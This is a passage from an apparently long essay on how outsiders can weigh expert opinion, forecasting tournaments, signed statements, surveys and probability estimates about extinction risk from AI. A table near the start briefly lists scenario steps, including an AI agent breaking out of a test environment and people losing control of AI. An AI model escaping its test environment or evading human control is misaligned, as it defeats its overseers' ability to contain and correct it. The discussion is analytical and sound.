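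Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing their research. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of those physicists answered the same questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist. If specialists can't tell from the way somebody talks whether that person does the research, a novice can't either, and should look instead at what the person has built, measured or published.

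Interactional expertise is enough to assemble a scenario. Someone who can talk to virologists, grid engineers and economists can put the steps in a sensible order, notice when one is missing, and ask specialists questions they can answer. If only contributors to the relevant fields could write scenarios, each scenario would need a team like the 38 people who wrote the mirror-bacteria article.

Being able to follow a field's papers isn't enough to vouch that a technical step would work. titotal has the training to follow the papers on diamondoid machines, but asked Moriarty what had happened in the laboratory and declined to judge the last simulation. The grade for diamondoid machines therefore rests on what Moriarty's team did. On an assessment sheet, a generalist may supply the claim, the field and the reference, but only a contributor to the field should be listed as having checked the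 claim.

Goldman makes a related distinction between the main questions in a field, such as whether a virus would spread, and questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. He calls people who have mastered only the second kind experts in a weak sense. A good science journalist can be one, and is often the best guide to whether specialists still disagree.

### When experience makes a judgment trustworthy

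Contributors to a field can still be poor judges of some questions about it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' errors, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that people should trust an experienced person's intuition only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person needs long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead don't. Confidence is a poor guide because people can feel sure of themselves whether or not these conditions hold.

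Mizrahi takes a harsher view of experts in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are hardly more likely to be true than novices' and that they have much the same biases. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why this could be true of political pundits but not of chess masters.

People who build AI models meet both conditions, quick feedback and regular patterns, fairly well. An engineer who changes a training run can see within hours or days whether it helps, and performance has risen regularly with computing power for years. Forecasting human extinction meets neither condition. Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody has learned what the early signs look like, and nobody would survive to learn from a correct forecast.

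Kahneman and Klein also noticed that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not others, and may not know which are which. An engineer can therefore be an authority on one row of the sheet but not on the next.

| Step | Regular patterns? | When does feedback arrive? | Whose experience counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next model writes better code | Yes | Days to months | Engineers who train models |
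| An AI agent breaks out of a test environment | Some | Soon, if anybody notices | Security researchers |
| A virus that an AI designed grows in cells | Yes | Days | Virologists |
| Quarantines and vaccines stop an outbreak | Some | Months or years | Epidemiologists |
| People lose control of AI permanently | None known | Perhaps never | Nobody's |
| Every human dies | None | Never | Nobody's |

Worked models and calculations can still give the last two rows some backing, but no one's intuition can, however many AI models that person has trained. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that AI experts who disagree about whether the technology will transform society mostly disagree about non-technical matters, such as how far ahead anyone can predict a technology. They report that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks,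 said his worry about extinction comes from being "mildly depressed".

Hinton is also an example of an expert whose authority covered only half of a prediction. In 2016 he said that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any human and radiology would no longer be a profession. Ten years later the number of radiologists is still growing, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Hinton now says he was wrong partly for an economic reason, because faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and spent his days reading scans. The half about AI has held up better, and Hinton counts about a hundred approved systems that interpret scans.

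Townhall, a conservative outlet, treats the episode as a reason to be wary of legislating on AI. But specialists who step outside their field can be wrong in either direction. Someone who misjudges how hospitals respond to cheap scans might as easily misjudge how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, and be too optimistic.

### The case of Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed.

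Rutherford was talking about the process his laboratory knew best, firing charged particles at nuclei, and he was right about it. Nuclei repel the particles and nearly all of them miss, so the few hits release far less energy than the beam uses. Within weeks, Szilard thought of using neutrons, which nuclei don't repel because neutrons carry no charge. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would keep multiplying without a beam.

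Szilard didn't know which element would do this and spent years investigating the wrong ones. In 1933 his claim would have been at grade 1 because it named a mechanism without quantities. At the end of 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. In 1939 Szilard and others measured about two new neutrons for each nucleus that split, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

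Rutherford had decades of prompt feedback on what happens when a particle hits a nucleus, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on which processes remain undiscovered. When a specialist calls a step impossible, an outsider should ask which process the specialist has ruled out and whether the scenario could use another. This example isn't a reason to trust amateurs over specialists, since Szilard was a trained physicist and other physicists accepted his idea once they could measure the neutrons.

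### The forecasting tournament

Goldman thought a person's record might be the best evidence a novice can get, because claims that only experts can judge today often become easy to check later. Only someone who knows astronomy can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anybody there can see for themselves. The record has to include the failures. Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that Roger Babson, an early American economic forecaster, heavily advertised the forecasts that had worked out. A forecasting tournament prevents this because everyone commits to answers in advance and the organisers score the bad ones too.

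The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest one on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. These are the median forecasts for 2100, which Rose Hadshar and the institute set out for AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* for all causes together:

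| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. They argued for four months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, and hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if people look for confirmation when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant years but not for near ones, which Karger and colleagues would expect if that explanation is right. This pattern also fits Kahneman and Klein's condition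 about feedback.

Neither group represents its side perfectly. Only 29 AI specialists estimated the risk of extinction, and about half of all the experts dropped out before the end. Around 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat AI as a leading threat.

The case for trusting the superforecasters on distant years is also incomplete. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters did better than the specialists mainly at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

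### How the short-range questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions about it, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. The largest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

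The specialists weren't always closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The real price was $7.50. The specialists forecast that machines would take 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air a year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. In both cases the specialists expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did. The same was true for AI, where the specialists were closer to the truth. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

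AI forecasts made after the tournament were also mostly too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

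In March 2025, Todd, a writer on AI, argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Progress was still faster than he forecast. He expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

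The least accurate forecasts were about open problems in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2027. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had predicted this, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

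Todd's results come from a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good. He attributes his own errors partly to expecting AI to fall back towards its slower earlier trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found smaller errors in forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The one clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 points too low.

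Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found that people in all camps were overconfident. He asked them for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer, and they were free to answer 0 to 100. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, their ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could be right.

### What a good record shows about extinction

These records are mostly about how capable AI will be, which is an early row on the sheet. On the wider effects, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would barely have changed GDP and employment by now. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people in the industry correctly predicted that AI would improve very fast, but that transforming the world is a separate prediction. A catastrophe scenario requires both predictions to come true.

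The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the participants who did best on the 38 questions held any particular view of the long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. Waiting for more results won't quickly show whether the superforecasters or the specialists are more believable either. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent and the specialists put it at 0.35 percent, so a reader who started out equally inclined to believe either group would learn almost nothing if none had happened by then. For 2050, the figures were 0.73 and 5 percent. If there had still been no catastrophe by then, the reader's odds would move only to 51 to 49 in favour of the superforecasters.

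The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress counts against their low figure for extinction, but perhaps less than people assume. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the specialists' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The specialists' median was about nine times as high before this assumption and six times as high after it, so most of the gap must come from what the two groups think would happen once such AI existed. The participants' arguments included whether an AI would bother to kill millions of people in remote places and whether people would hand over critical systems, and predicting a benchmark score correctly gives nobody special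 authority on those questions.

Forecasts of smaller disasters may eventually provide a more relevant record. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast the harm that AI will do. Harford says its questions range from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. He observes that Tetlock, who pioneered the scoring of forecasts and is involved in the project, normally sets a deadline and waits, which doesn't work for extinction. Forecasts of the smaller losses can still be scored that way.

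The best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to other kinds of question. A forecaster who is good at predicting accidents that kill a thousand people would still need a separate argument to extend those predictions to extinction.

### Interests on both sides

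Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the papers funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. An interest can bias researchers without their lying, by affecting which questions they ask and when they stop looking. Novices can often find out about interests more easily than about anything else on Goldman's list. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, because the colleagues a novice might consult will share it.

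In the AI debate, people disagree even about whether vested interests favor overstating or understating the risk. Marcus says in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent human-level AI gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some chief executives of wanting regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Harford adds that any striking forecast brings attention and can make the forecaster's reputation.

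Some people have made sacrifices to give their warnings, as their defenders usually point out. This makes it unlikely that they are lying for profit, but it doesn't make them right. Coxon resigned before his equity vested. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, though he also mentioned his age. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. People who leave may also gain new interests from their next jobs. Kokotajlo now leads an organisation known for its scenario of rapid AI progress, and Tsimerman has founded an institute for mathematical AI safety. Both organisations would matter less if the danger turned out to be small.

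People who offer reassurance about AI risk also have interests at stake. Andreessen invests in AI companies, which strict regulation could make less valuable. Executives who call the risks manageable are selling the product. Marcus has argued for years that language models fall short of their makers' claims, so he has a reputational interest in doubting a scenario in which their successors take over the world. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the same is true of safety researchers who are paid to study the risks.

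Interests are easier to weigh one row at a time. An AI company benefits when investors believe that its systems will soon be extraordinarily capable. It gains much less if customers and governments believe that nobody will be able to control them. Hubinger's claim that superintelligence may arrive within years therefore helps sell his employer's shares. When he says that it might kill everyone because alignment is unsolved, he is probably speaking against his employer's interest, unless Marcus is right about the publicity. Andreessen's interests favour claims of both high capability and low danger. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to make them, so their professional interest ran against their conclusion.

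A good forecasting record can outweigh an obvious conflict of interest. Company leaders had the most to gain from predicting rapid progress, but by Todd's count they also came closest to what happened. Ignoring them because of their shares would have led to worse forecasts than accepting their predictions and allowing for some delay. Nobody has a comparable record on permanent loss of control or extinction, so when someone on either side of those questions has an interest, there is good reason to ask for the worked mechanism or the calculation and to put little weight on their word.

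## Reading endorsements, surveys and probability estimates

When a scenario lacks a worked-out mechanism, its defenders often cite eminent people who are worried, a survey of researchers, or a probability estimate, while critics cite eminent people who aren't worried. Both are offering evidence about opinions, and readers can easily mistake which opinion a signature or survey answer records.

### What the signers agreed to

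The best-known list of signatures is on the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. The signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

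The sentence gives no route to extinction, no date and no probability, so people who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it. Suppose that 90 percent of the researchers who find Larsen's virus scenario convincing would sign, along with 60 percent of those who don't. A signature would then multiply the odds that the signer finds the scenario convincing by only 1.5. If the text had described the virus route step by step, perhaps 80 percent of the convinced and 5 percent of the unconvinced would have signed, and a signature would have multiplied the odds by 16. Even then, a reader would know only what the signer thinks of the route, and would still have to find out whether the signer knows any virology.

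The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. An open letter earlier in 2023 had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and some of its critics agreed about the risk but opposed the pause. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, according to The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. A shorter text attracts more signatures, but a reader learns less from each one about what the signer believes.

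The website sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Bill Gates and a congressman, but also Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. Robock's and Parthemore's views would be very useful to an outsider assessing the nuclear route, but the sentence they signed mentions nuclear war only as a comparison. Their signatures are therefore no evidence that an AI could start a nuclear war or that the smoke would kill everybody.

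Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told PopSci that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". One way to test this is to remove the signatories who work for AI companies. Bengio, Hinton (who had just left Google) and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, remain, along with many other professors. Baker may be right about some of the executives, but self-serving hype can't explain the whole list.

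The signatures on the 2023 AI extinction statement are good evidence that many serious researchers worry about extinction, which is the claim the organisers most wanted to establish. They don't show what share of the field agrees, because the organisers didn't publish how many people declined to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does mention that the leaders of Meta hadn't signed.

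### The statement on Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is easier to misread. The same organisation released it on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers point out that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

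Some of the signatories agree on little else about AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, counts safety researchers, open-source advocates and AI ethicists among them, as well as accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc, and Marcus, who thinks that warnings of imminent human-level AI were free publicity for the companies. They can all sign because the warning in the text is Anthropic's rather than their own, so a signature can be an objection to racing towards a real danger or to using an exaggerated one as marketing.

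The list therefore provides almost no evidence for or against the claim that AI could kill everyone. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the letter is an accusation about the company's stance, not a technical test of its models.

Signatures from people with such different outlooks are better evidence about Anthropic's conduct, since these people are less likely to share a blind spot. They may still have conflicts of interest. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. This is the easiest charge to check without relying on signatures, because anyone can compare the two versions of the policy.

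A missing name is even weaker evidence of a person's view than a signature. The Center for AI Safety argues that many safety organisations depend on money from Anthropic's leadership and hesitate to criticise the company for fear of losing that money. If that is right, some people who agree with the statement did not sign it.

### A letter closer to a mechanism

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that is relevant to one item on many assessment sheets. They write that their employers believe the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing this research.

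Recursive self-improvement is an early step in most AI scenarios, and these signers are specialists in it because they do the work that AI would take over. They are also best placed to know what their employers expect. But the letter gives no rates or quantities, so on its own it supports a grade of 1, a named mechanism. It doesn't cover later steps, such as a virus or a failed quarantine.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), strongly supports the letter and praises its wording, which lets people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. That wording is good politics, but it also means the 1,224 signatories can't all be counted as people who expect extinction, although some surely do.

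### How many opinions a list contains

Three hundred and fifty signatures look like a lot of evidence. How much they are worth depends on how far the signers would be wrong together. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, each estimate has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters around the truth), and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, their errors have nothing to do with one another, and if it is 1, they always make the same error. The variance of their average is

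σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the whole group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the opinions of 350 people have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 350/105.7, or about 3.31, independent opinions. Adding more names barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.33 here.

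| People | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 350 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten people already provide most of the evidence that thousands could. Three virologists who reached the same conclusion from their own laboratory work, with errors unrelated to everyone else's, would add nearly as much evidence as all 350 signers.

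The formula is a rough guide here, because it applies to numerical estimates and a signature shows only agreement. The 0.3 is also an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured ρ for opinions on extinction. ρ probably isn't small, because many of the signers know or have worked with each other and, like many sceptics, take their arguments from the same few writers.

A group whose errors are highly correlated can still be right. If all 350 people accepted an argument because it is sound, their errors would be correlated but tiny. To find out whether it is sound, a reader has to examine the argument itself and write out its steps.

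### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

A survey improves on a list of signatures because it also records the people who disagree. The most frequently quoted one is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California. In autumn 2023 they questioned researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered.

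Grace and her colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent.

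People often misreport this as "AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent". The figure is conditional on such machines existing, has no deadline, and covers any outcome as bad as extinction. It therefore can't be compared directly with the forecasting tournament's 3 percent among specialists, which was for extinction by 2100 and wasn't conditional on such machines existing.

Small changes in wording changed the answers. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median was 5 percent. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent, although losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it. Rating a specific scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes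 it is the error Tversky and Kahneman found in the forecasts about Poland.

The questions about timing produced a much larger gap. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A group whose answers differ by 69 years depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations does not have a settled view for a survey to measure.

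About 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted took part. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Based on the lower figure, the share among everyone contacted would be about 6 percent if no non-respondents agreed and about 91 percent if all of them did. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but where it falls between them depends on who chooses to answer such surveys. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention non-response among the survey's serious limitations.

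Even if everyone had responded, the survey would be limited because AI researchers are specialists in only some of the scenario's steps, and respondents didn't say which routes to an extremely bad outcome they had in mind. They also answered in 2023, before a run of AI progress that most forecasters underestimated, so the survey is now mainly a record of what the field thought then.

### When few people name extinction as their top worry

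In April 2026 *Nature* reported on a newer survey in which 3 percent of respondents named extinction as their top worry. This figure reflects how respondents rank their worries, which is different from how probable they think extinction is, so it doesn't show that researchers have become less worried since 2023 or that one of the surveys is wrong.

Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, and all think AI is certain to spread false information and likely to cost many people their jobs. Asked for their greatest worry, 97 might name one of those two harms and three might name extinction. Few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry either, but most buy insurance against it. The median estimate of 5 percent is therefore compatible with the 3 percent, which is a share of people, not a probability of extinction. The 3 percent is evidence against the claim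 that extinction is most researchers' greatest worry, but neither the 2023 statement nor the AI Impacts survey supported that claim.

Rankings also depend on the list of options. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats severity separately. Extinction is a degree of severity, and any of the three causes might lead to it. If a questionnaire offered "terrorists using AI" and "extinction" as alternatives, a biologist who feared that terrorists would use AI to cause extinction would have to choose between them.

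Surveys of the public have the same ambiguities, and the respondents have less expertise. The press release for the 2023 statement cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. People could agree with that because they expect AI to kill them, because they expect to lose their jobs, or because they dislike what phones have done to their children. A poll like that is useful to politicians but gives no reason to change any grade on a grading sheet.

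A survey could be much more useful if it followed the sheet. Its designers would ask virologists about the virus and epidemiologists about the quarantine, have each group assume the earlier steps, and ask what evidence the answers rest on. Such a survey would be slow and expensive, and would not produce a single headline number.

### Whether the percentages rest on anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They republished their essay in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction. They do not object to forecasting in general.

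One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car insurance the reasonable choices might give answers within 20 percent of each other. For AI, people have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these contains information about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

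The estimated chance of extinction depends heavily on the reference class. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which would make the chance of extinction in any one century about 0.01 percent. If the class is instead other human species that shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*, the chance looks close to 100 percent, because all of them are gone. Forecasters have no statistical test for deciding which class AI belongs to.

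Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though nobody has recorded one, because they have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size increases, and can estimate the energy that would cause a global disaster. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far more tenuous than the asteroid model's. These estimates also don't address whether people could control such a system.

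That leaves personal judgment, and the estimates vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the same speculation anyone might come up with.

### Why a good record can hide a bad extinction estimate

Forecasters usually answer criticism of their probability estimates by pointing to their record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, using a thought experiment, that a good record can hide large overestimates of rare events. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives an answer below 1 percent, so an event with a chance of one in a million gets an estimate 10,000 times too high. By their estimate, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common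 scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, before the perfect forecaster was 95 percent likely to have the better score.

Those figures assume that the two people forecast different sets of events, so luck in the questions far outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough. The tournament had 172, so scores still can't show that a forecaster routinely overstates tiny risks.

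The logarithmic scoring rule can heavily penalise a forecaster for understating a small probability, and the penalty is infinite if they give 0 percent to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster who is unsure should lean towards the high end. They suspect that published estimates are also too high for social reasons, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

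This part of the case is weaker than the rest. People who think AI is very dangerous may also refuse to work on it, and people who make a living from it have a motive to think it's safe. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A critic who says the estimates can't be trusted but are probably too high is making an estimate of the same kind.

### Refusing to estimate also implies a number

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to decide anyway. Suppose a measure costs *c* and would cut the risk of extinction by a fraction *r*, and the loss would be worth *L*. In terms of average costs and benefits, the measure is worthwhile if the probability *p* satisfies

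*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

A government that rejects the measure is acting as if *p* were below that threshold, whether or not anyone has estimated *p*. The table shows the threshold if each of today's 8.3 billion lives is valued at $1 million, much less than American regulators use, and future generations are not counted.

| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if it halves the risk and *p* exceeds | Worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 1 percent and *p* exceeds |
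|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.00024% | 0.012% |
| $1 trillion | 0.024% | 1.2% |
| $10 trillion | 0.24% | 12% |

The disagreement among forecasters doesn't affect whether a cheap and effective measure is worth funding. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 and the specialists' 3 percent are both far higher than needed to justify it. But a measure that costs a trillion dollars and cuts the risk by 1 percent is worth funding at the specialists' figure and not at the superforecasters'. The objection that nobody can justify these estimates is most damaging in such cases, because the policy depends on which estimate is used.

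Narayanan and Kapoor's own example supports the reply up to a point. They note that governments don't worry much about extinction from an alien invasion. Ignoring that risk seems sensible, even though it also lacks a reference class and a validated theory. So people do sometimes judge a probability to be low enough to ignore without either.

But the reply proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Rejecting one measure implies only that *p* is below some threshold, and a government could believe that with almost any precise number in mind, or none. The fraction *r* is as much a guess as *p*, and people rarely argue about it. Most importantly, a decision may need a number, but that doesn't make a particular person's number any good. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy also still holds. They think a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release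 of open AI models, must give them reasons they could in principle check. "An expert said 10 percent" doesn't meet that standard, while a worked mechanism with a good grade comes much closer.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single percentage mixes how the evidence leans with how much evidence there is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the two separate.

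If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at a third. Belief and Plausibility also account for the sides you haven't seen. The Belief is 1/6, or 17 percent, because only one of the six sides definitely has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, or 67 percent, because the three hidden sides might have stars too. The gap between them reflects what you don't know about the hidden sides.

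To apply this to a catastrophe, an expert divides 100 percent into three parts: *C*, how far the evidence supports catastrophe, *N*, how far it supports no catastrophe, and *I*, ignorance. Then

- Belief = *C*
- Plausibility = 1 − *N*, which equals *C* + *I*
- probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The die has *C* = 1/6, *N* = 2/6 and *I* = 3/6.

The same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and a policymaker would want to know how much is behind an estimate. Hubinger's figure is more than 10 percent, but take it as 10 percent for simplicity. He might have weighed a lot of evidence and found nine tenths of it reassuring. Then *C* = 0.1 and *N* = 0.9, with no ignorance, and Belief and Plausibility are both 10 percent. Or he might have very little evidence, divided in the same proportion, with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.009 and the remaining 0.99 ignorance. The probability is still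 10 percent, but Belief is 0.1 percent and Plausibility is 99.1 percent.

### Combining two experts

Lohn's worked example has two experts, who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. In one version of it, neither is ignorant of anything, so the remaining 85 and 80 percent is all evidence against. Multiplying the parts gives every combination:

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.80) |
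|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| First expert: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so catastrophe gets 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 3 + 29, or 32 percent.

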